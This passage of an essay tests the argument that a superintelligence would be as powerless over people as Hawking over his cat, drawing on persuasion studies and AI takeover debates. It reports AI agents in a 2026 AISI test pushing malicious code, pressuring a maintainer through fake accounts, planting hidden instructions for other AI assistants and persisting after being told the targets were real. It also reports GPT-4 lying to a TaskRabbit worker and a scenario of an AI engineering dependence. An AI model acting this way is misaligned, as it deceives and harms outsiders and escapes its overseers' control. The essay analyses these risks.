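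Intelligence also has to explain destruction that nobody intended, because human numbers and appetite might seem enough to cause it. A good test is the moa of New Zealand, nine species of flightless birds, the largest of which weighed more than 200 kilograms. Polynesian settlers arrived around 1300, and within about 150 years the moa were gone. The settlers probably numbered no more than a few thousand, had no metal and ate no more than other people. But they had ocean-going canoes, snares, fire and dogs, and they could tell each other where the birds nested. The moa were unusually easy to exterminate because they bred slowly and had never met a mammal that hunted them, but no other primate had even reached New Zealand.

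Under the repaired premise, an argument about AI has to compare machines with humanity and everything it has accumulated. The original wording invites a comparison between one machine and one person, with the machine as Hawking and the person as his cat. A machine cleverer than any individual could still be much weaker than humanity as a whole. A group of machines that could use what humanity has accumulated, add to it faster than people do and keep the additions to themselves would have the kind of advantage that people have over gorillas.

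## Whether the comparison carries over to people facing an AI

Human dominance over gorillas is a guide to AI only if a superintelligence would stand to people roughly as people stand to gorillas, and the two situations differ in several ways. People understand language, so a machine can persuade, hire, deceive or threaten them, which Hawking cannot do with his cat. But a machine starts without a body, and people, unlike gorillas, can see the danger coming, organise, refuse the machine access to what it needs, and choose how to build it.

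### Persuasion

Cegłowski thought that an AI would have to talk to people to get what it wanted, and that it might be as bad at thinking like a human as people are at thinking like a cat. Researchers can now test this, which nobody could do properly in 2016. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the largest experiments, in which 19 language models argued with 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a model for about nine minutes, and rated it again. Their final ratings averaged 9.4 points higher than those of people who had no such conversation. With one of the models, about 40% of the effect remained a month later.

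Giving the models information about the person they were arguing with added less than half a point. Telling them to pack their messages with facts and evidence worked much better. Arguments that work on people in general were nearly as effective as personal ones, which counts against Cegłowski's view that manipulation requires a good model of the other mind, at least for political opinions. In the most persuasive combinations of model and method, about 30% of the claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

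Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues then compared newer models with human experts in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026). The 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. They raised agreement by 8.3 points, and the AI systems raised it by 4.6 points more. The AI's advantage came from speed and volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it only tied with debaters who had practised against it.

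An AI can change someone's opinion without getting them to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions. A signature counted only if the participant entered a name and email address on a separate website. A persuasive conversation raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another, compared with a chat about a neutral topic. On Dahl's measure, the larger effect is a power of about 0.2, compared with 0.98 for his threat to fail a student. The increase came mostly from people who already supported the cause, and the methods that changed the most opinions were not the ones that produced the most signatures.

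An AI that isn't trying to persuade may have no effect, even on people who trust it. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, entered participants in a lottery for £97 and asked how much they would give to a malaria charity if they won. People who had discussed the decision with ChatGPT offered £25.80 on average, compared with £28.30 for those who had talked to another participant and £30.40 for those who had talked to nobody. These differences were small enough to be due to chance. Participants rated the chatbot as far more trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers. When the researchers gave the model the decision directly, it allocated the whole £97 to charity every time, but the amounts it suggested in conversation averaged under £37. The model seems to have adapted to the participants more than it influenced them.

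These experiments show that a machine can influence people with words far more easily than a person can influence a cat. That influence falls far short of control over a species. The researchers paid people to take part, signing a petition takes little effort, and nobody argued the other side. A machine that asked people to give up something important would face opponents, who might have AI systems of their own. But if a few helpers were enough, it wouldn't need to persuade everyone.

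### Hiring a pair of hands

Lacking a body puts a machine at a disadvantage. Gray answered in MIRI's reply that it could hire someone on TaskRabbit. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, tried a version of this in 2023, according to OpenAI's report on GPT-4. The model asked a TaskRabbit worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out programs. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model replied that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle. The task was not physical, and the researchers had helped the model reach the worker, so the test is better evidence that a model can lie to a helper than that it can find one by itself.

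In Anthropic's Project Vend, people did physical work for an AI. In 2025 the company let its model Claude run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. Claude chose the stock and set the prices, and staff from Andon Labs, a company that tests AI models, filled the shelves. According to Claude's instructions, they charged by the hour. The shop lost money, partly because Claude sold metal cubes for less than they cost. The Andon Labs staff had also agreed to the arrangement in advance, so Claude did not have to persuade a stranger to help.

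Models can also obtain money. In 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen sent $50,000 in bitcoin to Truth Terminal, a social media account whose posts were written by a language model under its creator's supervision. A model with money and an internet connection could probably pay someone to deliver a parcel or put a cat in a carrier.

These cases support Gray on small jobs. They don't show whether a machine could hire people for a project that would alarm them if they understood it. The machine might divide the work so that no worker saw the purpose, as human criminals sometimes do. But building a factory takes permits, suppliers and many months, which would give more people a chance to ask what it was for.

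### The maintainer who refused

In July 2026 a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, went wrong in a way that bears directly on Cegłowski's premise. AISI had asked AI agents to find protected data in a simulated computer network. To see what they could do, it gave them internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse.

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs. In 10 of them, an agent acted against real people or organisations outside the test. There were 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's model Mythos 5. In the most serious case, an agent submitted malicious code to a public software project, then made fake accounts and used them to pressure the project's maintainer, who decides which changes to accept. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

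Nobody had told the agent whether it could deceive people, and in some runs a faulty prompt led it to believe that the task had no legitimate solution. AISI also can't say when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people. These conditions make the test a poor guide to how often such behaviour would happen in ordinary use.

Cegłowski could point out that the agent needed one person's agreement and did not get it, just as Hawking could not get his cat's. But in the story Cegłowski was mocking, the machine has to talk people into connecting it to the internet. AISI had already connected its agents so that they could download tools. People often give AI systems access for their own reasons, which removes a step that he expected to be difficult.

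The agents also sought help from other AI systems. One tried to plant hidden instructions where other people's AI coding assistants might follow them. Another left public messages offering to collaborate with agents working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts and files that agent had left behind. As other AI systems do more of the work, an AI may therefore need to talk to people less.

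AISI says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented the agents from succeeding. How much protection vigilance gives depends on how many people have to agree. If Hawking asked five people who each had an independent 50% chance of agreeing to help, he would very likely find one willing assistant, but the chance of all five agreeing would be only 3.1% (0.5⁵). A software project can therefore gain protection by requiring several reviewers to approve each change. The benefit shrinks if the reviewers aren't independent, for example because they all rely on the same AI tool to check the code.

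### Refusing access

People can organise such checks because they can foresee the danger. Grace argues that much of a modern person's power depends on what society allows, such as whether others will employ, pay, listen to or vote for that person. People could refuse to do any of this for AI systems. If a system's earnings go to its owner, as they usually would, it cannot get rich by working hard. Its intelligence would mostly add to what its owner and the owner's customers can do.

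Governments have already withdrawn access to particular AI models, a kind of control that gorillas have never had over logging companies. Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that the United States imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, in June 2026, forcing the company to suspend access to both. The government had lifted the restrictions by 30 June. Anthropic could then release Fable 5 widely, but only approved American organisations regained access to Mythos 5.

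The test that went wrong took place the following month at AISI, an institute whose purpose is to find such dangers. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and it says it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough. Refusing access also has drawbacks, since a system that can do nothing without permission is less useful, and its competitors may be less cautious. If a machine can get what it needs from any one of several rival companies, it needs only one of them to provide it, just as Hawking needs only one assistant out of five.

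Grace also raises the possibility that AI systems could persuade people to hand them power, for example by claiming to be an oppressed minority. In her scenario, the main obstacle is that people widely understand the systems' goals, so foresight would protect people only as long as they kept believing the warning.

### Yudkowsky and Soares on power

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI, and Nate Soares, its president, believe that no such precaution would hold against a mind far enough ahead. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) argues that a superintelligence could destroy humanity if it wanted to. According to *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, a largely critical review in The Argument, they compare this to a modern army easily defeating one from the 1800s, and to human dominance over other animals. A tiger can eat a person, but humanity could kill every tiger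 and has to work quite hard not to do so by accident.

The army comparison, like Pizarro's capture of the Inca ruler, involves a gap in technology but not in intelligence, so it doesn't show how quickly greater intelligence would produce better technology. The comparison with animals holds for tigers but not for every species, since people have failed to eradicate rabbits from Australia. With eight billion people on every continent, humans are in some ways more like rabbits or rats than like tigers. But rabbits survived myxomatosis by breeding quickly and becoming resistant, and people breed far too slowly to do the same. They would have to defend themselves by thinking and cooperating, and a superintelligence would by definition be better at thinking.

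In one of the book's scenarios, an AI releases a virus that seems mild but causes hundreds of rare cancers, so that people turn to the AI for cures. Yudkowsky and Soares use this to illustrate how many options such a machine might have, not as a prediction. People in the story cooperate because the machine has left them no good alternative, much as a cat walks into its carrier when the owner has blocked every other hiding place. An AI that needed people's help could therefore sometimes create a reason for them to help.

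The reviewer accepts that intelligence leads to power but prefers to argue by comparison with parents and children. Small children can't trap a parent in a room, because they don't know what it would take. The reviewer thinks that most plans for containing a superintelligence resemble five-year-olds' plans for raiding the cookies, and doubts that people would follow even a perfect plan, since they already run code written by AI without checking it.

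Parents' control over children is an imperfect analogy for an AI's control over people, because parents have more than better plans. They are stronger than their children, own the house and control the money, while an AI would start with none of these advantages. Parents also often fail to make a child eat or sleep, much as the genius in Cegłowski's example fails to command a cat. The analogy is most convincing about deception, where experience and planning matter more than strength.

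The reviewer mainly disagrees with Yudkowsky and Soares about goals. Yudkowsky and Soares assume that nobody can soon build a superintelligence that lacks the ability to form and pursue its own long-term goals. The reviewer says that they barely argue for this, and that most sceptics expect companies to build a much better version of ChatGPT, which would answer questions honestly and have no further goals, rather than expecting to outwit a hostile machine. If the sceptics are right, a system could be intelligent enough to take power but never try to.

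### Choosing what to build

Chimpanzees did nothing to steer the evolution of humans, whereas people will control many aspects of how they make and empower AI. Carlsmith considers this difference a more important weakness in the chimpanzee comparison than any doubt about intelligence. People can choose what to train an AI on, test it before release and abandon a design that behaves badly.

Carlsmith adds that this control may not be adequate, and that evolution is a worrying precedent. Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, yet it produced people who use contraception. Training may likewise reward one thing and produce a system that pursues another. The developers of AISI's agents had already trained them to behave well, so AISI did not think it necessary to tell them to leave outsiders alone, but that training was not enough for Mythos 5.

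In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer raises a different problem, which would remain even if the training worked perfectly. He imagines that ants had somehow made humans serve them. In one version, humans get great satisfaction from killing anteaters near ant colonies, so they set up vast farms to supply more anteaters to kill. The ants could not have foreseen this, because they have no concept of a farm.

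Safer rules make the humans less useful to the ants. If the humans are only allowed to give information, they can tell the ants where food is but cannot explain an infectious disease. If they are only allowed to act in ways that ants can recognise, they can lead a sick ant away from the colony but cannot develop a drug against the fungus that is killing it. Conitzer finds no arrangement that is completely satisfactory by the ants' own standards. Even if the weaker side can choose the stronger side's goals, it may not know what to ask for.

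People are much better placed than ants because they can learn about things they did not understand before. Someone who has never heard of bacteria can grasp the idea in an afternoon. It is hard to judge whether there are facts that people could no more understand than ants can understand disease, and Conitzer notes that no human could give an example of an option beyond human imagination. He also suspects that many people who work on controlling AI are thinking of a much smaller gap between people and AI. Being able to choose what to build probably helps people most with early systems, whose behaviour they can still check.

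### Ability and motive

Cegłowski doubted that a very intelligent machine would be ambitious, citing the most intelligent person he had ever met, a roommate who lay around smoking cannabis and playing *World of Warcraft*. Gray answered in MIRI's reply that companies can make money from systems that solve more problems, but not from idle ones. He also thought programmers would find it easier to specify a goal to maximise than laziness, so limiting a system's ambition would take deliberate work.

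Grace is less convinced that the market favours ruthless systems. Employers often prefer someone who follows the rules to someone who advances the company's interests in unexpected ways, and buyers of AI may feel the same. Having a goal also does not always make seizing power worthwhile. Grace would like some good romance, and controlling the universe might help, but the drawbacks would far outweigh the benefit. The same could be true of an AI whose job is to increase a shop's sales. Carlsmith worries that power would be useful for almost any aim, so a capable planner would have some reason to seek it. They disagree about how often that reason would outweigh the drawbacks, which should shrink as the AI becomes more capable.

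The July test offers a little evidence that motive can vary independently of ability. AISI published a follow-up in October 2026, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. According to Kumari, AISI found that Mythos 5 continued its attacks even after researchers repeatedly told it that the targets were real people with no part in the test. When asked, it often acknowledged that it might cause harm, though its reasoning also frequently treated real targets as simulated. When Anthropic restarted the test from one point in the transcript, Mythos 5 attacked in 83% of the replays, while three other models attacked in 0 to 13%. The other models may have been less capable or quicker to suspect a test. But submitting code to a public project is not difficult for a modern model, so some of the gap probably reflects what the models were inclined to do.

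A motive can be harmful without being hostile. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that most things a superintelligence might do would kill people as a side effect, for example by using up the oxygen or producing too much waste heat. People have harmed gorillas in much the same way, by clearing forests for timber. On this view, people would be safe only if protecting them were one of the machine's goals. Grace replies that a system which learns human values from examples might learn them well enough. Programs that learned to draw faces from photographs rarely leave out the nose, although a child drawing from memory might.

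### One dominant species, many kinds of treatment

People dominate cats, gorillas and chickens but treat them very differently. They keep cats mostly for company. They have little use for most gorillas but want the land and timber around them. Poachers do hunt gorillas for meat, and tourists pay to see them. People raise chickens for meat and eggs, and kill more than 70 billion a year.

Being useful to people has not protected chickens from harm. In 2014 Martin Zuidhof and colleagues reported raising several strains of meat chicken on the same feed. At eight weeks old, birds of a 1957 strain weighed about 0.9 kilograms and birds of a 2005 strain weighed 4.2 kilograms. Breeders had selected for rapid growth, although it can strain a bird's legs and heart. Chickens are also the most numerous birds on Earth, so a species' survival is a poor measure of how well its members live.

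People treat animals differently even within a species. Australians who take their own cats to the vet also pay taxes that fund the poisoning of feral cats. Pet and feral cats have much the same abilities and face the same people, so the difference in treatment comes from what those people want. Nobody could therefore predict how a superintelligence would treat humans just by knowing how powerful it is.

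Cats are the usual example for anyone hoping that this could go well. People feed and shelter them and ask for little in return, apart from company and perhaps catching mice. As people became more capable, they got better at looking after cats, and now give them vaccines, surgery and scans. A vet can cure an infection that the cat could never understand, which is the kind of help Conitzer's humans were forbidden to give the ants. People also worked out much of what cats want by watching them, without cats having to explain it.

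However, people's kindness to cats is neither reliable nor complete. In early modern Paris, crowds burned live cats in midsummer bonfires for entertainment. Today owners sterilise most of their pets and keep many indoors for life. Breeders have given Persians faces so flat that some struggle to breathe, and the gene that folds a Scottish Fold's ears also damages cartilage in its joints. People have not reshaped most cats in this way, perhaps because they needed them to do little beyond hunting mice, which cats already did. People had more uses for dogs and changed them far more.

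People's affection for cats also draws on an instinct that an AI would lack unless its training produced something similar. Human parents evolved to respond to helpless infants, and a purring cat that wants food seems to exploit this. People can at least try to create such an instinct in an AI deliberately, whereas wildcats never chose what humans would find endearing. Language models have already learned from an enormous amount of writing by people who care about each other and their pets. It is still unsettled whether this makes a model care or only makes it good at writing as if it did.

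Even a well-loved cat has no say in the most important decisions about its life. A superintelligence that treated people as a good owner treats a cat would keep them safe, warm and well fed, and would decide where they lived and whether they had children. Many people would prefer this to extinction, but it would still be a permanent loss of power, which Carlsmith counts as an existential catastrophe.
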